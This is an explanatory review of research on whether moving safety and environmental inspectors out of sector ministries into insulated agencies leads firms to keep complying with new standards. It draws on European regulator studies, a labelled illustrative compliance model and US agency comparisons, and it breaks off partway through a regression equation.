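# Insulating specialist regulators from sector ministries: does it sustain compliance with new standards?

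## What insulation from a ministry means and what counts as lasting compliance

Governments often give a large industry its own department, or *sector ministry*, such as a ministry of energy, mining or technology. The ministry is meant to help its industry grow, and people judge the minister by output, such as megawatts added, tonnes shipped or firms attracted. In many countries the same ministry has also housed the industry's safety or environmental inspectors, whose strongest power is to stop production. The minister then sets the inspectors' budget and often picks their boss, while being judged on output that the inspectors can reduce.

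The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires member states to ensure an "effective separation" between the nuclear regulator and any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy (Article 8). It also requires them to provide for suspending, modifying or revoking a plant's licence (Article 7). According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), experts drew up the text between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. Reformers have argued for the same separation in other hazardous industries, and the idea now comes up for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument is that firms will comply more, and for longer, if inspectors are moved out of the ministry into an agency with expert staff and protection for its budget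 and leaders. That claim has several steps, and evidence for one step is often taken as evidence for the others.

### The terms

A *specialist regulator* is a public body, staffed largely by technical experts, that sets or enforces standards for one industry or one kind of risk. Its legal powers distinguish it from an adviser. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines a regulator by its statutory powers, such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. A body that must both promote and regulate an industry has a *dual mandate*. A sector ministry with an inspectorate inside it automatically has one, and an agency outside any ministry also has one if its founding statute assigns it both jobs.

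*Insulation* means the legal and practical barriers that stop a ministry or government from steering a regulator's individual decisions. An elected government can still decide how much risk the public should bear and write that into a standard, but not whether a particular plant has met it. The OECD draws about the same line, assigning policy priorities to the government and the decisions that serve them to the regulator, and concedes that grey areas will remain.

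*Formal independence* is the insulation a regulator has in law, through rules on who appoints its head, how long the head serves, on what grounds the government can dismiss that person, who controls the budget, and who can overturn a decision. *Actual independence* is how far the regulator decides without outside direction in practice. *Shall the law set them free?*, by the political scientists Hanretty and Koop (2012), defines actual independence strictly. An agency falls short if politicians threaten or reward it, or if its staff merely take politicians' preferences into account. An inspector who considers what the minister would want is not independent in this sense, even if the minister never calls him.

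### How far the law shapes the practice

Hardly anyone can observe those phone calls, so researchers use indirect measures. Hanretty and Koop collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies, including environmental regulators, in 17 Western European countries. They measured how often chief executives changed within six months of a change of government, and how quickly they turned over in general. One of their cases is the head of Denmark's environment agency, who resigned two years into a centre-right government that he thought wanted to starve environmental work of funding.

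Agencies with stronger statutes scored higher, but the effect was "only modest". A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of a country's rule of law had about twice as large an effect. The finding is also a little fragile. Before adjustment for differences between countries, formal and actual independence barely correlate (r = 0.03), and when Hanretty and Koop widened the six-month window to nine or twelve months, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10 per cent level.

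Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, used a richer measure on fewer cases. For 16 European regulators, they compared the statute with practices such as the frequency of contacts with politicians and politicians' influence on the budget. The fitted line has a slope of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43. With so few points, that is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The individual cases are more useful. Germany's financial regulator scored as more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's as less. Two OECD officials, Faisal Naru and William Below, go further in The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, writing that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. They name no example, but the German score does show that a regulator with a weak statute can be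 fairly independent in practice.

A single score for formal independence can also hide the provision that an inspectorate cares about most. Hanretty and Koop built their score from some twenty legal provisions and used the data to determine each one's weight. The rule on whether the agency's head may hold another public office got a weight of 1.52, while the rule on who controls the budget got 0.16. The low weight means that budget rules are only weakly related to the rest of the statute, not that money is unimportant, so an agency with a well-protected director may still have to ask the ministry for its money. In its 2018 safety guide on organising and staffing nuclear regulators, the IAEA calls adequate and stable financing "fundamental to independence". Under the guide, the parts of government that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology should not decide or approve the regulator's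 budget, and the budget should not depend on fines.

### Independent from whom

"Independent" is an incomplete description until someone adds from whom. Four answers get mixed up:

- From the sector ministry. The officials who promote the industry cannot give the regulator orders, set its budget or choose its head. The IAEA guide is mainly about this separation, and it accepts that a regulator works inside the state's legal and budgetary framework and so cannot be independent of government in every respect.
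- From the elected government as a whole. Neither the prime minister nor any other minister can steer a decision. *For-cause removal protection*, a rule that lets a government dismiss an official only for stated faults and not for policy disagreement, serves this purpose.
- From local government. A national statute may shield the head office while a mayor or governor, who needs the plant for jobs and taxes, pays the inspectors in the field.
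- From the regulated firms. Where this fails the result is *capture*: the regulator serves the firms it oversees, or their political allies, instead of its legal purpose.

Suppose a country moves its mine inspectorate from the mining ministry to the labour ministry. The mining minister no longer has any control over it, but provincial governors still pay for the field offices, and their budgets depend on mining royalties. An inspector in the capital can close a mine without asking anyone, while an inspector in the provinces has to consider whether closing one would put her office's funding at risk. The inspectorate is insulated from the sector ministry but not from local government. A researcher who codes it as "independent" from the year of the reform will average across inspectors with different degrees of independence.

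Separating a regulator from its ministry can make it more dependent on the industry it regulates. Funding a regulator through industry fees frees it from the ministry's budget office, but the OECD warns that a badly set fee may leave it underfunded, captured by the industry or undermined by the government. Hanretty and Koop cite a related idea from Maggetti's earlier work, that relying on the regulated firms may strengthen an agency against politicians. Separation from the ministry can also limit the industry's influence, since the OECD notes that firms that cannot sway a regulator directly sometimes press ministers and members of parliament to do it for them.

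### From a statute to a safer plant

Belief in independent agencies, as Hanretty and Koop put it, rests on "a complex causal chain" that runs from the statute to behaviour, then to decisions, then to outcomes. Their own data cover only the first link. For safety and environmental standards the chain looks roughly like this:

| Link | What researchers can count | What it would take to last |
|---|---|---|
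| Legal design | Rules on appointment, removal, budget and appeals | The next government keeps the rules and follows them |
| Enforcement effort | Inspections, orders, penalties | Inspectors keep coming after the first campaign |
| Firms' compliance | Share of plants that meet the standard when someone checks | Plants still meet it years later |
| Harm avoided | Deaths, spills, illness, pollution levels | Harm stays low when production picks up |

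Any row can change without a change in the row below it. A new statute can pass without changing how inspectors work, and firms can pay their fines and keep violating the standard. Firms can also comply fully with a standard that targets the wrong hazard, which makes nobody safer. The last row can also change without any improvement in compliance, since pollution falls in a recession when factories cut their hours.

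*Durable compliance*, the third row held over time, means that firms still meet a standard after the first inspection campaign has ended or the government has changed. To show it, a researcher needs at least one measurement taken after that point. Such measurements are scarce, and so is research on the lower rows generally. Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, observes that political scientists have mostly asked why governments create independent agencies and have paid less attention to what happens afterwards.

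Environmental policy shows the gap between law and conduct. In *Environmental Institutions*, Wilson (2020) looked at 33 countries in what he calls a non-scientific survey and found that 31 had framework environmental laws. He also cites a 2019 United Nations Environment Programme report, which concluded that such laws too often exist mostly on paper. Drawing on seven case studies and desk research, Wilson argues that the choice between a ministry and an "independent" agency matters less than political will, resources and day-to-day freedom from political interference. Because that freedom is itself actual independence, his argument is compatible with insulation and counts only against reforms that stop at formal structure.

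### Why more fines do not prove more compliance

Penalties are easy to count, which makes them tempting evidence. The number of fines in a year is the product of four quantities:

fines = plants × share inspected × share of inspected plants in breach × chance that a breach leads to a fine

A reform can produce the same number of fines whether or not compliance improves. If inspectors visit 10 per cent of 1,000 plants, chosen at random, 30 per cent of plants are in breach, and every breach they find leads to a fine, there are 30 fines. If a reform doubles the inspections and firms change nothing, there are 60 fines (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30). If the reform instead quadruples the inspections and halves the share of plants in breach, there are also 60 fines (1,000 × 0.40 × 0.15).

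A falling total of fines is just as ambiguous, because it could result from better compliance or from less enforcement. Dividing fines by inspections helps only if inspectors choose plants at random. Good inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the breach rate they find depends as much on which plants they choose as on how well the industry complies. Readings from an instrument that the firm cannot tamper with, or visits to randomly chosen plants, are better evidence of compliance than any count of penalties.

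### What is different about a new standard

With an old standard, the equipment is already in the plant, the operators know how to run it, and past disputes have settled what the wording means. A new standard may require a method that nobody on site has used, and the firm pays much of the cost at the start, before it knows whether its competitors will pay too. Because there is no settled practice yet, a firm that delays can claim, sometimes truthfully, that it is still working out what the rule requires. Inspectors who cannot judge an unfamiliar method have to take the firm's word for it. The IAEA guide accordingly treats the competence of the regulator's staff as part of its independence.

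A firm weighs the up-front cost of compliance against the penalties it expects, so a filter that will run for fifteen years is a poor purchase if enforcement will probably lapse after the next election. Insulation is supposed to help by producing a *credible commitment*, a promise that firms believe because the government has made it hard to break. The OECD uses this argument mainly for investors in networks such as energy and water, who need to know that political pressure will not push prices below cost once they have built. Those investors want the promise kept, whereas a factory owner facing a new emissions limit may hope the government breaks it. Gilardi and Maggetti report that European countries have given their energy, telecoms and finance regulators more formal independence than those for food safety and the environment, so legal protection is weakest in the fields where firms have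 the most to gain from a broken promise.

New standards also differ in how much upkeep they need. Once a plant has built a blast wall, it goes on complying almost regardless of what the regulator does. A scrubber, which washes pollutants out of exhaust gas, uses power whenever it runs, so its owner can save money by turning it off. A survey showing that firms bought the equipment is therefore enough to establish lasting compliance for blast walls, but not for scrubbers.

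### Comparing places with and without a reform

Compliance may rise after a reform for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper equipment or a slump. The standard way to deal with this is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in places that had the reform with the change in places that did not. If compliance rises from 60 to 75 per cent in a region that moved its inspectors out of the ministry, and from 58 to 68 per cent in a region that left them there, the estimated effect is 5 points. The first region gained 15 points, but the second region's gain suggests that 10 of those would probably have come without the reform.

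The method assumes that both regions would have moved in parallel without the reform. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the years before it, which can support the assumption but not prove it. The assumption is harder to defend for safety reforms, because governments often pass them after a disaster, when frightened firms might have improved anyway. Dirty plants may also move from the reformed region to the other one, which makes the comparison region look worse and the reform look better. The estimate also covers only the years in the data. If inspectors swept the whole region in the first year after the reform and the data stop at the end of the second, the 5 points may be due entirely to the sweep.

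## How a ministry weakens enforcement and what removing its powers changes

A ministry can usually get inspectors to be more lenient with an industry without telling them to. If the inspectorate is part of the ministry, the minister picks its head, sets its budget, controls its hiring and pay, approves the rules it enforces and can overturn its decisions. Reformers replace each of these powers with a legal protection, but governments have found ways around most of these protections. The best-documented cases come from competition, telecoms and energy regulators in Europe, where ministries and regulators have fought in public and sometimes in court. These accounts show how the powers work but don't measure whether firms complied.

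### Appointing and dismissing the head

One crude way for a ministry to weaken enforcement is to sack a director who closes too many plants. The usual protection is a fixed term during which the director can be removed only for cause. Open dismissals seem to be rare in Western Europe. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher, 2002) followed the senior members of competition, utility, media and stock-market regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Italy from 1990 to 2001 and found no formal dismissals. Between 13 and 17 per cent of them resigned early, often for personal reasons or for a better job. In the United States, the Supreme Court took up the legality of for-cause protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

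Sacking a regulator's head attracts attention, so a ministry that wants a replacement waits for the term to end. Most of the political replacements Hanretty and Koop found among the chief executives they studied were people whom the government had declined to reappoint. Portugal's government did not renew the chairman of its competition authority after he argued with ministers about his antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. The head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading was also not reappointed. Some observers told the *Financial Times* that this was because he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries, while others thought he was not up to the job. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the reason was politics or performance.

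A regulator's head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the ministry towards the end of the first. A single non-renewable term removes that reason, but the government still chooses the successor. The OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*, which uses 2018 data on 163 regulators in 47 countries, found that a government or ministerial body usually appoints the head. An independent selection panel took part at 44 per cent of the regulators.

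Long terms of office also protect regulators who are loyal to the government. Hungary's 2010 media law set up a Media Council that parliament elects, and the prime minister appoints its chairman for nine years. A term of that length would get the highest score on the usual indices of formal independence. But the legal scholar Annetje Ottow points out in *The Different Levels of Protection of National Supervisors' Independence* that the governing party's majority was so large that the opposition would have nobody on the council for at least nine years.

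### Budgets, hiring and pay

Even when ministers cannot dismiss a regulator's director, they can weaken enforcement by cutting the resources it needs, such as inspectors, laboratories and fuel. These cuts draw little attention because nobody has to defend a decision about a particular plant. Thatcher found that governments seldom used their most visible powers over regulators after creating them, but did limit the regulators' resources.

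The main protections for a regulator's budget are fixing it for several years and funding it with fees the regulator collects from industry. In the OECD's data, most budgets were still annual. Roughly half of the fee-funded regulators set the fee themselves, and most of the others had to propose it to parliament or the executive for approval. A ministry can also control how a regulator spends its budget once it has been approved. Spain's competition and markets commission, the CNMC, for example, needs the approval of several ministries to hire and keep permanent staff and to spend money already allotted to it, including on outside studies, research and IT.

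European law is meant to prevent this. Under the 2009 electricity directive, an energy regulator must have "autonomy in the implementation of the allocated budget" and adequate staff and money. Nine years later, the CNMC, which regulates energy among other things, still needed those approvals. Even a government that fully complied with the directive would keep some leverage, because the budget must still be allocated and the directive doesn't specify how much money or how many staff are "adequate".

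Control over hiring also affects what a regulator knows. The political scientist Kathleen Bawn argued in 1995 that politicians choose an agency's procedures when they decide how independent it will be, and that these procedures can limit its information. In Europe such limits have included duties to consult a ministry's generalists and restrictions on hiring consultants or short-term experts. An inspectorate limited to the ministry's general pay scales will also struggle to recruit the engineers whom the firms are trying to hire.

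Legal protection may also cover a regulator's board but not its staff. When the Netherlands made its competition authority autonomous, only the board acquired that status, and the staff who prepared the energy decisions did not. A ministry could in principle influence the staff's work before it reached the board. The energy directives therefore bar staff as well as managers from seeking or taking instructions, and the Dutch government had to include the staff in its implementing bill.

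### Rules and individual decisions

Ministers usually keep a say in setting standards. Few of the regulators in the OECD's sample issue industry standards on their own, though many enforce them. That fits the usual division of labour between government and regulator, but a minister can draft a general rule so narrowly that it leaves the regulator only one possible decision.

The Dutch competition authority set the charges of a gas network company wholly owned by the state. The law let the Minister of Economic Affairs issue general policy rules but forbade instructions in individual cases. The minister issued a "policy rule" on how to treat this company's rates, and an association of energy producers went to court, arguing that the rule left the authority's board with virtually nothing to decide. The tribunal agreed that the rule was an individual instruction and annulled the board's decision.

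Parliaments can do the same by statute. Germany's telecoms act exempted "new markets" from regulation as a general rule, until the European Court of Justice held in 2009 that EU law left that judgement to the regulator. In 2011 the Dutch parliament voted to make large cable companies open their networks to competitors, in the same week that the telecoms regulator published a draft finding that the market needed no such duty. The European Commission opened proceedings against the Netherlands. In the Dutch case, parliament wanted stricter rules than the regulator did, so insulation would have protected a decision not to impose the duty on the cable companies.

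A ministry can interfere with a regulator without giving it instructions. In January 2011 the French National Assembly voted six to five in a night session to let the government place a commissioner inside the telecoms regulator. The commissioner would not attend the regulator's deliberations but would be able to put any question on its agenda. The minister behind the plan said it would improve dialogue and that the energy, competition and financial regulators already had such an official. The Senate rejected the plan after a European commissioner threatened legal action.

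A ministry's most direct power over a regulator is to overturn its decisions. Reforms that remove this power usually let only courts overturn them. Where ministers have kept the power, they have hardly used it. Thatcher counted six cases between 1973 and 2000 in which a German economics minister overrode the cartel office's refusal to allow a merger, the last of them in 1989. The number may be low because ministers rarely wanted to intervene, or because the regulator avoided decisions it expected the minister to reverse.

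In the Dutch, German and French disputes, someone outside the government could say no to it. European law does not give every kind of regulator that backing. Ottow shows that data-protection authorities must have "complete independence", which the Court reads as freedom from direct and indirect influence, while the media directive says very little about independence. When the Commission objected to Hungary's media law, the Hungarian government announced changes, but none to the composition of the council. A mine or chemicals inspectorate may have only its national courts to rely on, and a government that loses there can change the statute. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, by Rangoni (2022), calls such a reversal "de-delegation".

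### Why a promise to enforce is hard to believe

The credible-commitment argument for insulation is more general than the argument about stopping particular acts of interference, and concerns what firms expect. It started in monetary policy, with a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, summarise its logic. A government promises low inflation, and firms and workers set prices and wages. The government can then boost employment by letting inflation rise a little. Firms and workers expect this and build the inflation into their prices and wages from the start, so inflation rises but employment does not.

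The government may have meant its promise when it made it, then found that a different policy suited it better once everyone else had acted. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The standard remedy is to hand the decision to a central bank whose governor cares more about inflation than the government does and does not face voters.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulation in the 1990s. He argued that politicians want to commit to long-term policies, but short-term options keep tempting them away. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller similarly argued in their 1996 book on telecoms that a government that caps prices to restrain a monopoly can later lower the cap to please voters, and that investors won't invest in networks if they expect this.

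Delegation solves the problem only if the politician has no opportunity to influence the agency's decisions and the agency is not prone to the same changes of mind as the politician (Gilardi 2007). Most of the legal protections described above serve the first condition. The second depends on whom the government appoints. Governments normally prefer to delegate to people who think as they do, which political scientists call the *ally principle*, but a government that wants to be believed has to give up that preference.

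Governments may also insulate agencies out of self-interest. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, lists political uncertainty as a rival explanation, since a government that fears losing office may want to stop its successors from changing its policies. He adds that *veto players*, the parties or institutions whose agreement any change requires, can partly substitute for insulation. Where four coalition partners must agree before anyone can relax a standard, firms have reason to expect it to last, whatever the inspectorate's statute says. Hanretty and Koop's data fit this, since agencies in countries with more veto players scored higher on actual independence. Insulation should therefore matter most where one party can change policy alone, although that party can also repeal the insulation.

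Doubt about whether a ministry will enforce a safety standard can make enforcement less likely. If most mining companies expect the ministry to give way as soon as the copper price jumps, few of them buy the equipment. Enforcing the standard then means closing much of the industry, which makes the minister even more likely to give in. Unlike a telecoms investor who distrusts the government and can build elsewhere, a company that already owns a mine will usually stay and operate without the equipment.

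### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much a firm's expectations can matter. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data.

Suppose a firm can pay K once and meet a new standard for good. If it does not pay, an inspector catches it in any given year with probability p, and it then pays a penalty F. Enforcement survives from one year to the next with probability s, and once it lapses it does not come back. The firm values money a year from now at δ times money today, where δ is a little below one. If it never complies, its expected penalty is pF·δs for next year, pF·(δs)² for the year after, and so on. These terms add up to pF·δs/(1 − δs), so the firm complies if

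K < pF · δs / (1 − δs)

Let K be 10 million, F 20 million, p 0.15 and δ 0.95. Only s varies in this table:

| Yearly chance that enforcement survives (s) | Further years of enforcement the firm expects | Penalties avoided by complying | Chance of being caught (p) at which the firm would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.7 million | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 6.0 million | 0.25 |
| 0.81 | 4.3 | 10.0 million | 0.15 |
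| 0.95 | 19 | 27.8 million | 0.05 |

At s = 0.70, the firm would spend 10 million to avoid about 6 million in penalties, so it does not comply. At s = 0.95, with the same standard, fine and inspectors, compliance would avoid about 28 million in penalties. The firm breaks even at s ≈ 0.81, where it expects enforcement to last a little over four more years, or about one parliament.

The last column shows that more inspection can substitute for credibility. If s stays at 0.70, the government can get the firm to comply by raising the chance of being caught from 15 to just over 25 per cent. But once s falls below about 0.35, the firm won't comply at this level of fine even if the government catches every violator every year.

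A ministry can also use this substitution against an insulated regulator. Suppose legal protection for the director raises s to 0.95, but the ministry still controls the budget and cuts inspections by two thirds. Then p falls to 0.05, the avoided penalties drop to 9.3 million, and the firm does not spend the money to comply. Rules on dismissal and on overturning decisions mainly affect s, while budgets and hiring mainly affect p, so a reform that protects the director but leaves the budget under ministry control may not change firms' behaviour.

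The calculation is different for standards that a firm meets through yearly running costs. If a scrubber is already in place and costs 1 million a year to run, the firm compares that with this year's expected penalty, pF, which is 3 million, and leaves the scrubber on. The firm does not need to consider how long enforcement will last, but once enforcement lapses, p becomes zero and the firm has no reason to keep paying. For a one-off installation such as a blast wall, it is enough that firms expect enforcement when they buy it.

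Many standards impose both purchase and running costs. If the firm must buy the scrubber for 10 million and then pay 1 million a year to run it while enforcement lasts, it saves 2 million instead of 3 million in each year of enforcement, and the break-even s rises from 0.81 to about 0.88. The more expensive equipment is to run, the more credible the regulator must be before firms will buy it, and the more persistent enforcement must be afterwards.

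In the model, legal protection raises s by assumption, but reformers have to show that it does so in practice. Firms cannot observe s, so they have to guess it from the statute and from how past governments treated their regulators. Excellent legal protection may therefore do little at first to raise their estimate of s for a new agency with no track record.

### How researchers score a statute

Testing the argument requires a measure of formal independence. Most researchers start from a questionnaire that Gilardi adapted from research on central banks. It covers the agency head, the board, relations with the government and parliament, and control over money and organisation. The possible answers to each question are ranked from least to most independent. On dismissal, for instance, an agency ranks lowest if the government may remove its head for a variety of reasons, in the middle if it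 may do so only for reasons unrelated to policy, and highest if it may not remove the head at all.

Someone then has to combine the answers. The OECD gives its questions equal weight and scores each regulator from zero (best) to six (worst).

Koop and Hanretty, the same two political scientists who studied chief executives' tenures, let the data set the weights with a technique from educational testing. An examiner learns more about a pupil from a question that only good pupils answer correctly than from one that everyone gets right. In the same way, each legal provision has a difficulty, α, and a discrimination, β, which measures how sharply it separates independent agencies from the rest. If θ is an agency's underlying independence, the model is

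logit(probability of a given answer or a higher one) = β(θ − α)

where the logit converts a probability into a scale without upper or lower limits. The method avoids arbitrary weights but can give odd ones. In their data on competition authorities, the question of whether the statute has any provision on dismissing the head got a discrimination of 225.5, while no other reported value exceeds 1.3. A figure that extreme probably means that the answer split this small sample almost perfectly. Control of the budget got 0.0.

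Their earlier index rates an agency funded by industry fees as more independent than one funded by government grants, but the table for competition authorities reverses that order. Either order can be right, depending on whether the concern is influence from the ministry or from the firms, but a single score cannot show both.

### Do more independent agencies do better work?

Koop and Hanretty used their index to test whether independence improves a regulator's work. They used 315 yearly observations of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They counted an authority as a new case whenever a government reformed it, which gave them 46 cases.

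The measure of quality is the one-to-five star rating from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. The ratings combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with the editors' judgement. About one in seven of the experts the publication approached replied. The ratings are stable from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.958), but agree only moderately with business executives' views of how well antitrust policy works (0.38).

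More independent authorities got better ratings. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of four stars or more. Raising its formal independence to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40 per cent. Wider legal powers had an effect of similar size, and adding 100 staff had a smaller effect. The number of staff was a significant predictor, but neither the authority's age nor its staff relative to the size of the economy was. The staff figures are head counts, so they do not show whether technical skill matters.

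The study cannot show what happens when a government moves an authority out of a ministry. It left out authorities inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, because too few had ratings, so it compares only more and less independent agencies. Authorities also get higher ratings for pursuing former state-owned companies and government-sponsored distortions of competition. Doing so already shows actual independence, so part of the effect may come from measuring independence twice.

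The individual countries are a mixed bag. Germany's cartel office has one of the weaker statutes in the sample and rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority, which has the strongest statute of all after a reform in 2013, got three. Governments that strengthened a statute during the period got varied results:

- Greece reformed in 2012, and its authority went from 2.5 stars at the end of the old arrangement to 3.5 in 2014.
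- Portugal's authority had three stars before and after its reform.
- The Dutch authority lost half a star after a reform in 2013 that also merged it with other regulators.

One to three years is a short time to judge a reform, and the ratings cover the authorities' work, not whether firms obeyed the law. Still, Koop and Hanretty's result is some evidence that a better statute produces better enforcement.

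### Appointing friends to independent agencies

If the law stops a minister from steering an agency, the choice of who runs it matters more. *Between politicization and independence* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) describes how formal independence limits political influence but also gives governments a strong incentive to appoint people who already agree with them.

He studied about 700 top appointments at some 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. According to scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, an article on the research, he found that governments responded to the loss of control that came with independent agencies by choosing more people with party ties for the top posts. If the pattern is general, a reform can raise an agency's score for formal independence while making its leaders more partisan.

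In Thatcher's sample, none of the 33 British regulators had a publicly known party affiliation, compared with 21 of 46 in France and 30 of 41 in Italy. Thatcher thinks governments largely followed national habits in filling public posts, so the same statute may produce different appointments in Italy and Britain.

A regulator's party membership does not prove that he obeys the government. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, headed Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, and for most of that time his opponents were in government. Hanretty and Koop think it unlikely that he was subservient to them. An ally in a protected post can resist the next government, which may be why he was appointed, but he is less likely to resist the government that appointed him. If the minister's party decides before an election that jobs matter more than emissions, a loyal regulator may come to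 the same view without being told to. The agency then fails Gilardi's condition that it must not share the politician's changes of mind. It is unclear how often this changes decisions. Ennser-Jedenastik notes in *Political Appointments and Regulatory Outcomes* that hardly anyone has systematically studied how partisan appointments affect policy outside central banks and high courts.

### Officials who slack or side with industry

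Removing the ministry also removes a supervisor, so it would be harder to stop insulated officials if they investigated complaints superficially, skipped procedural checks or wasted money. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in 2007 that job security encourages only "zealots", who care about the policy, to become experts, and that the rest, whom they call "slackers", have no reason to do the work.

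Koop and Hanretty tested part of this worry. If independence breeds slack, it should work better in agencies that must account for themselves, so they scored agencies on eleven duties to report to the government or parliament. They found no reliable sign that it did (p = 0.11). Agencies with more reporting duties got lower ratings, with the chance of four stars falling from 20 to about 12 per cent, though this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty suggest that routine reports take up time, and that officials who must answer to politicians may start to anticipate what those politicians want. Their list also counts needing government approval for an annual plan or an itemised budget as accountability. A ministry could use either to slow enforcement, so the measure may include some of the interference that reformers want to remove.

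The OECD's measure of accountability, which includes consulting stakeholders and publishing information on performance, is positively correlated with independence (0.60). Among the competition authorities that Koop and Hanretty studied, formal independence and the duty to report to politicians are almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.16). A regulator that publishes its reasoning is accountable without giving the ministry anything to approve. This looks like the safer design, although neither study tests it.

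Koop and Hanretty also respond to Gailmard and Patty, arguing that officials will still invest in expertise because they can take regulatory skills to the private sector. This is troubling for safety regulation, since inspectors who learn the trade partly because firms may hire them later have a reason to stay on good terms with those firms. Most regulators in the OECD's sample restrict the jobs that their leaders can take immediately after leaving, but a rule for leaders does not restrict the engineers who inspect plants.

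The economic theory of capture, which George Stigler and others developed in the 1970s, predicts that regulators will come to favour the firms they regulate. Producers organise because they are few and each has a lot at stake, whereas the people a standard protects are many, each usually loses little, and most never learn that a hearing is taking place. Thatcher found mixed evidence of capture. Most senior regulators neither came from the firms they regulated nor left to join them, and in some countries firms and regulators often fought in court. But the competition authorities did little to control mergers, which could reflect either capture or a lack of harmful mergers.

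All this evidence is about economic regulation, and much of it concerns authorities that oversee the whole economy. An inspectorate for a single industry deals with the same few companies every week and may depend on them for data and recruits. Koop and Hanretty expect capture to be much more likely in single-industry regulators.

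## Do agencies with a single purpose regulate more strictly? Evidence from the United States

When an inspectorate moves out of a sector ministry, the minister loses the power to give the inspectors orders, and the inspectors stop working in an organisation whose main job is something else. A reform can make either change without the other. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, treats the two as separate choices. It calls a regulator's relationship with politicians its *vertical structure* and the range of its jobs its *horizontal structure*.

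The United States is a good place to study the effect of an agency's range of tasks in isolation, because federal agencies combine tasks in many ways and the states enforce the same federal pollution laws through agencies of different designs.

### How a second job can weaken enforcement

*Structuring Bureaucratic Performance?* (2024), a study of state environmental agencies, sets out a theory of rival constituencies. Natural-resources departments often have a mandate to develop timber and fisheries, so some of the groups they serve stand to lose money from strict pollution control. Suppose one department manages public forests and also enforces limits on water pollution from sawmills. Its foresters work with the timber companies every week and need their cooperation. A separate pollution agency would hear mostly from environmental groups and would often be in open conflict with the sawmills.

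Professional habits may have the same effect. Forest and wildlife managers usually get results by negotiating with land users, and public health officials tend to prefer involving stakeholders in their decisions. Pollution inspectors are more used to telling firms to comply. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in 1989 that an organisation is likely to devalue some of its tasks when professional cultures clash inside it.

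Enforcement can also suffer without any clash, because a big department can neglect a small task. Kansas puts environmental protection and public health in one agency, which spends less than 3 per cent of its budget on the environment and nearly 90 per cent on running the state's health care finance system. The political scientist JoyAnna Hopper suggested in *The environmental health paradox* (2013) that unclear goals may lead such agencies to favour health programmes. The economist Eric Helland similarly wrote in 1995 that enforcement staff in natural-resources departments see their main mission as "making sure deer season goes off without a hitch".

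Researchers in public administration call the general problem *priority goal ambiguity*, meaning that staff with several missions are unsure which comes first.

### Reasons to keep the jobs together

The case for giving one agency several jobs is that the people doing them may need each other's information. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral dissertation on regulators with other duties, describes a congressional hearing in March 2010, after the financial crisis, on the US Federal Reserve, which both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed that no other body could match its expertise. Supporters of the arrangement added that close contact with banks gave it data for setting monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that a central bank might use monetary policy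 to protect the struggling banks it supervised and hide its own mistakes. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, but created a vice chairman to take charge of it and moved consumer protection into a new bureau with no other mission.

A mining department could make the same argument. Its geologists know where the rock is weak, and inspectors in a separate agency would have to ask the department for its maps. Carrigan and Poole add that a single organisation can avoid duplicating administration.

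*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model by Carrigan that covers both sides of this trade-off. In the model, ambiguity about priorities harms performance, but combining competing missions can still be better than separating them if the underlying tasks need coordination. Splitting up an agency is therefore a bad idea if its two halves depend on each other's work and will stop communicating once separated.

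Some agencies try to get the benefits of both designs by assigning their different jobs to separate staff, or by ranking their goals. But staff who rarely meet don't share information, and an agency that ranks its goals may neglect the ones at the bottom.

### Federal agencies with more than one job

Before Carrigan's dissertation, most of the evidence against agencies that combine regulation with other functions came from disasters. The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, for example, happened under a regulator that also collected oil revenue and handled offshore development. Because disasters are memorable, they are a poor guide to how often combined agencies fail. Carrigan looked for a pattern of failure across 144 federal agencies.

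His data came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He used only the results part of the grade, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a programme had met its goals. He then averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes for each agency, weighting them by funding. He counted an agency as a multi-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

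| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

Multi-purpose regulators scored about 9 points below all the other agencies taken together (47.9 against 56.9). Since the agencies differ in other ways, Carrigan fitted an equation that can be written as

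score = a + b × multi-purpose + c × political leaning + d × log(funding) + error

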